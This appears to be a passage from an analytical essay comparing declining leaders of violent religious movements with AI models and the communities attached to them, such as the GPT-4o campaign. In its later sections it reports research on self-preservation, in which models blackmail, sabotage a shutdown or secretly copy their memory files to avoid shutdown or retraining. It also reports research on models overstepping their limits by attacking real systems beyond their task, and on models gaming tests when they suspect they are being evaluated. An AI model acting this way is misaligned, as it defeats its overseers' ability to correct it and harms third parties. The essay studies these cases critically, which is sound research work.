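Taylor and Struve compared violent groups with peaceful ones to find out how they differ. They took 52 movements from two university databases and classed eight as violent. They scored each movement from 0 to 5 on ten attributes, using Aum, the Branch Davidians, Peoples Temple and Scientology as reference points. One attribute was charismatic leadership, which they judged by the leader's grandiosity and paranoia. The others included isolation, apocalyptic teaching, strict rules and state repression.

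Average scores differed significantly between violent and peaceful groups on eight of the ten attributes. Charismatic leadership averaged 4.25 in the violent groups and 2.05 in the peaceful ones. Six other attributes had larger gaps, which weakens this apparent support for the claim that leaders matter. Apocalyptic teaching, for example, averaged 3.75 in the violent groups and 0.82 in the peaceful ones. State repression was one of the two attributes that did not differ significantly.

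They also used social network analysis software to group movements with similar scores. At one setting, all eight violent movements fell into a cluster with seven peaceful ones. At another, which ignored low scores, the cluster contained seven violent and six peaceful movements. All six of those peaceful movements counted as having charismatic leaders, so paranoid and grandiose leadership did not help to separate the violent movements from otherwise similar peaceful ones.

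Taylor and Struve concluded that a new movement that falls into the first cluster has about a 50 per cent chance of becoming violent. This is far too high for religious groups in general, because violent movements made up about 15 per cent of the sample (eight of 52), but make up only roughly 1 per cent of American religious groups. The cluster contained all eight violent movements and about 16 per cent of the peaceful ones (seven of 44). At the same rates, if 10 groups in a population of 1,000 were violent, the cluster would contain all 10 along with about 158 peaceful groups. A group in the cluster would then have about a 6 per cent chance of being violent, even if the scoring worked as well on new groups as on the original 52.

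Taylor and Struve's method would probably work less well on new groups. They call the subjective scoring the biggest limitation of their study. They knew which groups had killed, took their attributes from writing about violent groups, and chose the settings for their clusters after trying several. The attribute that differed most between violent and nonviolent groups was "dramatic denouements", Bromley's term for a climax in which a group feels it must act. Their definition includes acting out violently, so the attribute partly measures the result it is supposed to predict.

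Some of the scores are also hard to accept. The thesis classes Synanon as non-violent, although its members beat people and put a rattlesnake in a lawyer's mailbox. Federal agents raided and besieged the Branch Davidians, but the thesis gives the group only 2 out of 5 for repression, on the grounds that it had trouble with the authorities only after it began breaking laws. If Taylor and Struve had scored how much pressure each group faced, regardless of what led to it, the difference between violent and peaceful groups might have been larger. Their result is therefore weak evidence against Hall and Bromley.

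The main problem with using the thesis to study decline is that it gives each leader a single score and does not record whether the leader became more paranoid over time. A leader who was suspicious all his life could get the same score as one who became suspicious a month before the killings. The thesis also has no separate scores for illness or drug dependence.

### Decline as a warning sign

Canada's intelligence service included leaders' troubles in a list of early warning signs it drew up in December 1999, when officials feared violence around the turn of the millennium. The list has five signs: more illegal activity, especially buying weapons; humiliating circumstances; a move to the countryside; more violent language; and a struggle over leadership. Humiliating circumstances include the arrest of leaders on minor charges and the failure of a prophecy. Doubts about a leader's physical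 health come under the struggle over leadership because they threaten the leader's control.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service applied the list to the Solar Temple and found several of the signs, including investigations, arrests and one leader's failing health. This shows that the list can describe a case whose outcome was already known, but it does not test whether anyone could have used the list in 1993 to distinguish the Solar Temple from other troubled groups.

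The Ugandan deaths came three months after the date on the report, so they offer a rough test of failed prophecy as a warning sign. The movement's prophecy for 31 December 1999 had failed, so an observer using that sign would have flagged the group. But the report also cites an estimate that about 400 groups around the world expected a catastrophe at around that time, and their prophecies failed too. *New Religious Movements* records only one major case of mass death among new religions for 2000, the Ugandan one, so failed prophecy would have produced hundreds of false alarms for one correct warning.

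False alarms can be dangerous. Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group in Texas, and the Concerned Christians, whom Israel expelled in 1999, were both rumoured to be about to commit mass suicide, but neither did. At Waco, according to *New Religious Movements*, Koresh's opponents gave federal agents false information that included a warning of possible mass suicide, and this contributed to the decision to raid Mount Carmel. Taylor and Struve also warn that confronting a group with a high score may provoke the violence authorities want to prevent.

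Dawson wants researchers to go beyond lists of indicators and study how groups become radical, partly because the same sign can mean different things to different followers. An official with a checklist would have recorded a sick leader in both Jones's and Applewhite's groups, but Jones's illness looked like devotion to many of his followers, while Applewhite's seemed to threaten his students' salvation.

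## Which of these triggers could an AI leader have?

An AI system cannot fall ill, take drugs or go to prison, so three of the four forms of leader decline cannot literally happen to it. But the company that runs it can replace it, change how it behaves or stop offering it, and a court or regulator can push the company to do so. Any of these might affect a group centred on an AI the way cancer or a police raid affected the human groups.

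The AI systems people become attached to are mostly chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing huge amounts of text. Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run one or more copies of the model. A developer that retires a model stops offering it to users but may keep the weights.

| Form of decline | Human example | What an AI lacks | Nearest counterpart |
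|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | Applewhite's belief that he had cancer | A body that ages or fails | Retirement, or replacement by a newer model |
| Drug dependence | Jones's barbiturates | A body for drugs to act on | Retraining or an update that changes its behaviour |
| Legal jeopardy | The warrant for Koresh | A person for the police to arrest | A lawsuit or official order against its developer |
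| Growing paranoia | Asahara's claims of gas attacks | Perhaps nothing, since the word describes behaviour | Suspicious replies, whatever produces them |

AI models have short service lives. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counts 641 days between the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o in May 2024 and its retirement from the ChatGPT app. A group that formed around one model could therefore lose its leader within two years, even if nothing had gone wrong with the model.

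An update can change a model's behaviour as suddenly as a drug changes a person's. An April 2025 update made GPT-4o so sycophantic that it went along with plainly dangerous decisions, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the update within days, much faster than a person recovers from addiction. That September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model during a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

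Legal pressure falls on the developer. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it faced eight lawsuits alleging that the model's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). A developer can protect itself by retiring the model, whereas Asahara's accomplices risked prison along with him.

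A human leader's reaction to a threat is hard to separate from his followers' reaction, because he tells them what the threat means. With an AI leader, either reaction can occur without the other. A model might resist its replacement without any user knowing, and users might fight for a model that has not objected.

### Do models resist replacement?

The best-known experiments are in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in June 2025. In one scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learned that the company was about to shut it down and that the person responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

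The scenarios were contrived. The emails included both a shutdown notice and an affair, which made blackmail an obvious option, and the models had few other ways to object. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means and turned to harmful ones when it had no alternative.

Anthropic believes the behaviour came mostly from the models' initial training on text. The safety training that followed consisted largely of ordinary chat and did not cover models acting on their own. Anthropic has since changed this training, and every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the same test. In one experiment, training a model on examples of good behaviour in similar situations cut its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, but when the examples also included ethical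 reasoning, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

Training can also produce the opposite result. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving, then tested them on 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats. The models learned to argue that replacement would destroy working relationships and leave work unfinished. How strongly a model objects to being shut down or replaced therefore depends partly on its developer's choices.

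The zero scores may be too low, because newer models often show signs of recognising tests. In a report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic declined to publish full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model had shown many clear signs of recognising the scenarios as tests. The company did not trust that the model would behave the same way in a real emergency. Researchers later suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was in a test, and its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports this result as a caution about its own experiments too.

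A model may also resist shutdown just to finish a job. *Existential Indifference* (2026) summarises more than 100,000 trials on 13 models by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. Sabotage rates reached 97 per cent even when models were told not to interfere. This behaviour does not require a fear of death like Applewhite's, but a devoted user who read the transcript might well see such a fear in it.

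Lynch and colleagues searched for striking failures in newer models from six developers. In one simulation, Google's Gemini had instructions to accept a shutdown gracefully, but it copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to make further copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it took down the visible request and made a secret copy. The researchers give no rate for this failure, so it shows only that a 2026 model can behave this way. Still, it is the closest any of these experiments comes to a leader asking the public to save him. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), by a different group, already counts such appeals as resistance, since its definition includes getting the user to argue against the shutdown.

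In another of these simulations, Claude Opus 4.5 acted through a human ally. It had concluded that its fictional employer was misleading the public about a safety test. Management told it to drop the matter, and the software blocked its messages to outsiders. The model then gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a message to researchers at other companies. It was trying to correct a misleading safety claim, not protect itself, and it warned her about the risk to her career. But a model trying to avoid retirement could use the same approach, and would have an easier time with people who already loved it.

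Some of the highest rates in this research involve retraining. Lynch and colleagues showed Claude models records of another Claude model refusing an instruction on moral grounds, and asked whether the other model had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer in 85.6 per cent of cases when told that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models, and in 16.7 per cent when told that a "yes" would have that effect.

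These models were protecting a kind of behaviour, not their own existence. The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to agree with, and models from other developers rarely gave the wrong answer. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong answers fell to 4.4 per cent when it had an explicit option to decline. Even so, the experiment suggests that a model might object more to a change in its values than to being switched off.

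### How users responded to the loss of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Thousands of users protested within hours, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the #Keep4o campaign. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some users wrote as if someone had died. One told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they represent the campaigners rather than users in general.

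Lai also found that users demanded rights such as choice or consent in 52 per cent of posts that described the withdrawal as forced or imposed, compared with about 15 per cent of other posts. Users were no more likely to express grief in the first group. That group contained only 31 posts, but the pattern suggests that feeling forced led people to turn a private loss into a political complaint.

The restoration also showed users that protest could work. Altman promised to give notice before any later withdrawal, according to ITPro, and on 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models now had the warmth users had asked for, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). It did not mention the lawsuits. Campaigners disputed the figure because free users could not select the model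 and ChatGPT kept switching others to a newer one. Even if the figure is right, it amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

This time OpenAI did not back down. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to keep the model, and that one woman told the BBC the "death" of her AI husband, Barry, had left her in tears. On 28 February about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco with hundreds of paper cranes.

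The campaign was still going in October 2026, when the petition had 23,930 signatures, but it was asking for less. According to 量子位, supporters first wanted OpenAI to bring the model back, then to release its weights, and finally at least to promise not to delete it. OpenAI had not replied. Software developers can still use GPT-4o through a separate service, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this too will end on 14 January 2027.

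Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, and their number peaked around the February retirement. In 46 per cent of the posts that made a specific demand, the demand was for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42 per cent it was for access to the model. Of all the posts clear enough to classify, only about 2 per cent were mainly about finding an alternative. Wu classified the posts with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and has only partly checked the results, so small differences between these figures mean little.

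There is one report of threats. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a technology podcast, reported in November 2025 that angry users were sending OpenAI employees threatening messages, many of them apparently written by AI. This report is second-hand and gives no numbers. Wu's study has no category for threats, so it cannot show how common they were.

Some campaigners believed that OpenAI was hostile to them. In a press release, the #keep4o community accused the company of secretly moving users to other models and of a "Culture of Contempt" towards vulnerable people. Both charges had some basis, so a group that wanted proof of persecution could have drawn mostly on real events. ChatGPT did switch models during emotional conversations, and in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon." According to Wu, OpenAI had also asked GPT-4o to write its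 own eulogy during the launch of GPT-5.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that GPT-4o organised the campaign. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, and that their attachment to it is itself a safety concern. If so, followers can respond to a threat to an AI even if the AI does nothing.

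The campaign is still weak evidence about what a violent group would do. Its participants were mostly scattered users with jobs and families who were free to stop posting. They lacked two of Dawson's three conditions, apocalyptic beliefs and isolation, so his account would predict their peaceful response. Their response doesn't show how an isolated commune would react to losing an AI it believed was its only route to salvation.

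### What developers promise about retired models

Anthropic has gone furthest in making retirement less final. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases or uses heavily itself for at least as long as the company exists. It also interviews models about their retirement and records their preferences, without promising to act on them. It does this partly because of how models behaved in the shutdown tests, and hopes they will be less likely to misbehave if real retirement gives them less to object to. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

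Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Paying customers can still use it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In its interview, the model described itself as "at peace" with its retirement but expressed hope that its "spark" would endure in future models. It also asked for somewhere to publish its reflections, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter. The company cautions that such answers can depend on the interview's context.

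These promises are limited. Storing a model's file does not help someone who wants to talk to it now, and Anthropic has not promised to keep every retired model available, because the cost rises with each one. The newsletter is a curiosity to most readers, but a group that thought the model was a prophet could treat each essay as scripture.

### Copies and deadlines

A group led by an AI has less reason than Heaven's Gate did to think that everything must end with its leader. Unlike Applewhite, an AI model can be brought back, as when OpenAI restored GPT-4o a few days after withdrawing it. As long as somebody keeps the weights, followers can hope for the model's return, so they have less reason to die when it is withdrawn.

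This depends on whether followers accept a copy as the same leader. Some do. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes similar attempts. Others think the personality is inseparable from one particular model. A user in Lai's study wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." For someone who believes this, replacement is a death even if the chat window looks the same. Belief in survival is not always calming either, since it made suicide easier to accept in Heaven's Gate.

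The timing of an AI's end is a greater danger, because a company usually announces the day it will retire a model. The Solar Temple could not know when Di Mambro's cancer would kill him, but Heaven's Gate took such a date from the approach of a comet. Notice gives users time to adjust, and the lack of it was one of their complaints in August 2025. It also gives a campaign a date to build towards, and posts about GPT-4o rose quickly after the announcement.

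In Wessinger's fragile millennial groups, the internal and outside pressures usually have different sources, such as a leader's illness and a police investigation. When a company retires a model, both pressures come from the same event, because followers lose their leader through an outsider's act. They would be right to believe that outsiders were about to end their leader, and mistaken only if they thought the company was doing it to persecute them, since the usual reason is cost.

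A group that ran its own copy of a model would not face a retirement date. Some developers already release their models' weights, and the GPT-4o campaigners want OpenAI to do the same. Releasing the weights would remove retirement as a trigger, but the developer could no longer correct the group's copy or switch it off. If the authorities then decided that the group was dangerous, they might have to seize its computers, and its members would experience that as a raid.

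## Can an AI system come to behave like a leader in decline?

AI models have begun to behave strangely even when no one was threatening to replace them. Some have accused business partners of crimes, and one insisted that it was a man in a blazer. Whatever the cause, a follower might find such behaviour hard to distinguish from a human leader's decline. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, told a reporter it loved him and threatened other users. Microsoft blamed very long conversations and limited each conversation to five turns. Researchers have since learned to measure how far a model has moved from its usual character.

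### Why a model leaves its trained character

A language model learns from text that includes the words of preachers, swindlers and ghosts in novels, and it learns to imitate all of them. Developers then train it to play one character, a helpful and honest assistant. This training makes the assistant the usual character but does not erase the others. Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from the character its developer trained it to present during a conversation or task.

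In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift in Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3, three models with public weights. They had each model answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles. They averaged the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it writes, for the roles and for its ordinary replies, then subtracted the role average from the ordinary one. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a reply's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character.

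Some characters far from the assistant resemble charismatic leaders. The zealot and the narcissist were among the roles least like the assistant in both Gemma and Llama, and the prophet was one of Gemma's most distant roles on a closely related measure. Both models began to write mystical, theatrical prose when the researchers pushed them hard away from the assistant. A model that leaves its usual character could turn into a prophet, though it need not.

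To find out when drift happens, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the assistant when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They drifted much further in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. They drifted most when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, demanded to know what their experience was like, or revealed emotional distress.

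Conversation length mattered less than these results might suggest. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models apparently stayed out of character because users kept sending messages that cause drift, rather than because the conversations had a cumulative effect.

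Drift can also reverse. In one test, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal stock-market tips and gave unethical advice. After several requests for ordinary explanations, it returned to its usual range, and it refused about half the time when the user asked how to get a fake passport.

Conversation length may matter more when a model's character comes from written instructions. Lu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models lost an assigned persona within a few turns, because their attention to the instructions weakened as the conversation grew. If a group instructed a chatbot to act as its prophet, the same effect could gradually make it act less like one.

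### Correcting drift

A model that has drifted isn't necessarily dangerous. Lu and colleagues gave models a role, let them answer one harmless question, and then asked for something harmful. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel about equally far from that persona.

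The researchers also tested a correction they call activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the assistant. At chosen stages of the model's computation, it applies this rule:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to a length of one, h·v is the current position along the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If h·v is 7, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, and subtracting −2 moves the position up to 5. The rule changes only the activations' position along the axis.

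Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent when prompts assigned Qwen and Llama characters willing to do harm. It did not lower their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. In another test, Llama exchanged messages with a simulated user in distress. Its replies were cautious at first, later described the user as unlike anyone it had met, and finally approved of the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the conversation with capping, Llama's reply treated the wish as a sign of serious distress.

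*Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier method that deals with one trait at a time. Researchers start with a description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and have the model write replies that show it and replies that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations for the two sets. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers can subtract the vector to suppress the trait or use it to monitor a model. Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to detect changes in character caused by further training, and proposed preventing them by steering the model during training.

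In principle, someone could make a persona vector for suspicion of persecution and use it to measure whether an AI leader was becoming more suspicious as it wrote. Jones's followers could judge only by his voice and his walk. But this measurement requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have. A group running its own copy of the model would have access, though it might not want to correct a leader it admired.

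It is also uncertain how well these results apply to the most capable models. Lu and colleagues did not test any of the leading models of the time, or any that reasoned at length before answering. AI models also stood in for human users, and people may talk to a chatbot differently.

### Breakdowns during long tasks

AI models have shown some of their strangest behaviour while doing routine work. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models a simulated vending-machine business with $500 in cash and a $2 daily fee. The models had to order stock by email, set prices and send a second AI to fill the machine. Each task was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

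In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that an order had arrived because it was the morning of the delivery date. The goods were still on their way, so its attempt to restock failed. Sonnet also misread the rules to mean that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a support team that did not exist, announced that it had closed the business, and then noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee. It emailed the FBI, within the simulation, to report an automated financial crime.

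An automatic message kept telling Sonnet to continue its mission. Sonnet replied that the business was dead and that "only crimes are occurring". It then issued imitation legal notices putting the total stolen at $24, and declared that the laws of physics made the business impossible.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before an order arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to him every day, and the deadlines in its legal threats shrank from thirty days to one second.

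Both models made a small mistake, blamed someone else and treated ordinary events as further proof. Asahara did much the same after his election defeat. The models also had no one to correct them, and the automatic reminder to Sonnet did not include the possibility that the delivery was late.

One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered. It had written that its business had failed, begged for something to do, and described its own despair as if it were a character in a story. Eventually it reread an old email and worked out from the date that the goods had arrived after it tried to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

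Backlund and Petersson considered whether the models broke down because their memory was full. Each model could see only the last 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of its history. But they found almost no correlation (0.167) between when the memory filled up and when sales stopped, and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. A more likely explanation is that a model tends to continue the text in front of it, so its own alarmed messages make further alarm more likely, but the study did not test this. It also ran each model only five times, too few to show how common such breakdowns were.

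In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, also had a version of Claude named Claudius run a small, real store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. On 31 March, Claudius described a deal with a woman at Andon Labs named Sarah, who did not exist. The Decoder reports that when a real employee pointed this out, Claudius became suspicious and threatened to change suppliers. It then claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*.

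The next day Claudius promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. When staff told it that a language model could not do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team, according to PC Gamer. It then invented a meeting in which security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to running the shop.

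Claudius reacted to correction with suspicion, as Jones often did. But its false explanation ended the trouble, whereas Asahara's talk of a conspiracy committed him to fighting imaginary enemies. Claudius also had less to lose by dropping its story, because it had no followers to impress and no crime to hide.

### How newer models do

The shop did better in its second phase, with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss became rare, though staff could still talk Claudius into bad decisions. Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent named Seymour Cash. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Firmer instructions eventually stopped this.

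Anthropic wanted the manager to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the manager shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A group that relied on one copy of an AI to check another could have the same problem, much as Jones's aides had learned to see things his way. People were better critics than the manager. When a staff member pointed out that a planned onion contract would break a 1958 law, the manager cancelled it and apologised.

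Andon Labs has since made the simulated test harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, models now run the business for a simulated year and must handle dishonest suppliers, demands for refunds, and late or failed deliveries. Confusion over a delivery set off most of the breakdowns in 2025. Futurism reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had outperformed GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the new version.

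By August, Claude Opus 5 was finishing a contest against two other models with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs estimates that a person with a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the ordinary version of the test. In the contest, the models agreed to coordinate their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. This looks more like ordinary cheating than losing touch with reality.

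These results suggest that the most spectacular breakdowns have become less common, but they do not show how often breakdowns occur. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test in which AI agents run vending businesses, notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. A model that regularly closed its business after three weeks could hardly earn a high average, but one that occasionally made wild accusations and recovered might still do well.

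### Changes that affect every copy

Further training can change a model's character in all its conversations, whereas drift affects one at a time. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. None of the examples concerned politics or human relations. Yet about 20 per cent of the new model's answers to a set of open-ended questions were malicious or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave almost no such answers.

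The effect depended on what the training examples implied about the character writing them. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that users asked for flawed code to teach a security class, the hostility did not appear. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a pattern of activations linked to villainous characters in the training text accounted for much of the change in behavior. They could reverse this change by training the model on a few hundred harmless examples. Narrow training therefore seems to have led the model to play a worse character in general.

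This is evidence that a model's character can deteriorate suddenly and by accident, but not that the model becomes paranoid, because the answers in the original study were more often cruel or domineering than frightened.

A change of instructions can alter a system's behaviour even faster. On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that an update had restored old instructions for about 16 hours, without changing the underlying model. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. The company removed the instructions and apologised.

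Jones got worse over several years, so the people near him had time to notice, cover for him or leave. An AI leader could change completely overnight, and followers who compared notes would find that everyone had received the same strange replies. They might take this as a revelation. But the developer could usually undo the change within hours or days, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

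A group with its own copy of a model would be safe from a developer's mistakes, but its members could make mistakes themselves. If they trained the copy further on their prophecies and complaints about enemies, they might change its character more than they intended. Betley and colleagues' results make this plausible, though their experiments did not test religious writing.

### When suspicion is correct

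AI models often have good reason to suspect that someone is testing them, so their suspicion is not always paranoia. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, examines new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In 96 per cent of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

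The figure does not show how well the model can recognise a test. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100 per cent in AISI's laboratory and be wrong nearly all the time elsewhere. Ruling out such general suspicion would require knowing how often Mythos 5.2 suspects a test when an ordinary customer asks it for help. Similarly, Jones had real opponents in 1978, but that does not show that he could tell a real threat from an imagined one.

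A model can behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, given a task with a tempting way to cheat, cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 per cent against 53). The post's title originally called the new model "Very, Very Paranoid", but its author changed it after a commenter raised doubts. The new title is fairer, since the model was responding to what the prompt had said about the benchmark.

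Anthropic has looked for the same effect in its models' internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test seemed to influence a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching, its developer may be unable to tell how it would treat devoted followers in private.

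A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026 AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

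It is not clear that the model believed it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The supposed simulation may have been a convenient excuse, like Asahara's talk of gas attacks. In four other incidents, the mistake was clearly in the test setup. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

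Believing that other people aren't real is very different from believing that they are enemies, but either belief can remove a reason for restraint. Asahara thought some of his own followers were spies, while Mythos 5 treated strangers as if they weren't real. An AI leader that believed its followers were characters in a test might give them advice it would never give to real people.

### Claims of persecution

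A system could claim that enemies were persecuting it, or that it was about to die, because such claims move people. Jones did this when he faked attacks and illnesses. A language model is trained on many stories about persecuted prophets and dying heroes, so it can produce such claims.

Some evidence supports parts of this idea. In the shutdown experiments, one model publicly asked strangers to copy its memory files, and developers can train models to argue for their own survival. Lu and colleagues recorded Qwen promising a simulated user that it would be with them forever. peralice caught Fable 5.2 misreporting how its own solutions worked. These cases show that models can make emotional appeals and false statements. None shows a model inventing persecution to win support, which remains conjecture.

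Suppose a chatbot told its followers that its makers were trying to kill it. It might be continuing a familiar kind of story or giving users the drama they had asked for. It might have learned during training that such claims keep people talking. It might also be right that it would soon disappear, since companies do retire models. The claim alone would not show followers which explanation was correct. A false claim that the model made mainly to people who could help it would be better evidence of manipulation.

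An AI's motive may matter less to followers than to researchers, because its false claims could frighten people as Jones's staged attacks did, even with no intention behind them.

### Where the likeness to human decline fails

The clearest difference is that an AI can start again. A user who opens a new conversation normally gets the original assistant back, without the earlier suspicions. Jones woke each day with the same fears and dependence on barbiturates. This protection is weaker for systems that keep notes. The models in Vending-Bench could save information outside their limited memory, and a note accusing a supplier of theft might revive the accusation long after the original messages were gone. Followers who preferred the drifted character could also paste its old messages into a new conversation.

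None of these experiments shows a model in pain or craving a drug. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about existential dread, but a novelist in good health can do that too. The Assistant Axis measures which character a model is playing, not what it feels, if it feels anything. Jones's dependence gave him a bodily need that persisted whatever anyone said to him, while a model's odd behaviour often stops when someone changes the messages or instructions that led to it.

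The lack of a body also removes some warning signs. The embassy officials who had lunch with Jones could see and hear that something was wrong. A model can drift a long way while still writing fluent, well-organised prose, so a visitor reading a few of its messages might not notice.

An AI's followers might not all share the same leader. Everyone at Jonestown heard the same man over the loudspeakers, but people using a chatbot usually have separate conversations, so the AI could act as a prophet with one member while helping another with a spreadsheet. If members compared their messages, some might lose faith, while others might decide that the AI revealed its true self only to those who deserved it.

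Followers also have much more influence over an AI's condition than residents of Jonestown had over Jones's. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the user's latest message largely determined how far the next reply was from the model's usual assistant persona. A follower who asked for help with a practical task would probably bring that persona back. But a devoted follower is more likely to ask the AI what it really is, and that question is one of the most reliable ways to make it drift.

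## Could the decline begin in the people around an AI?

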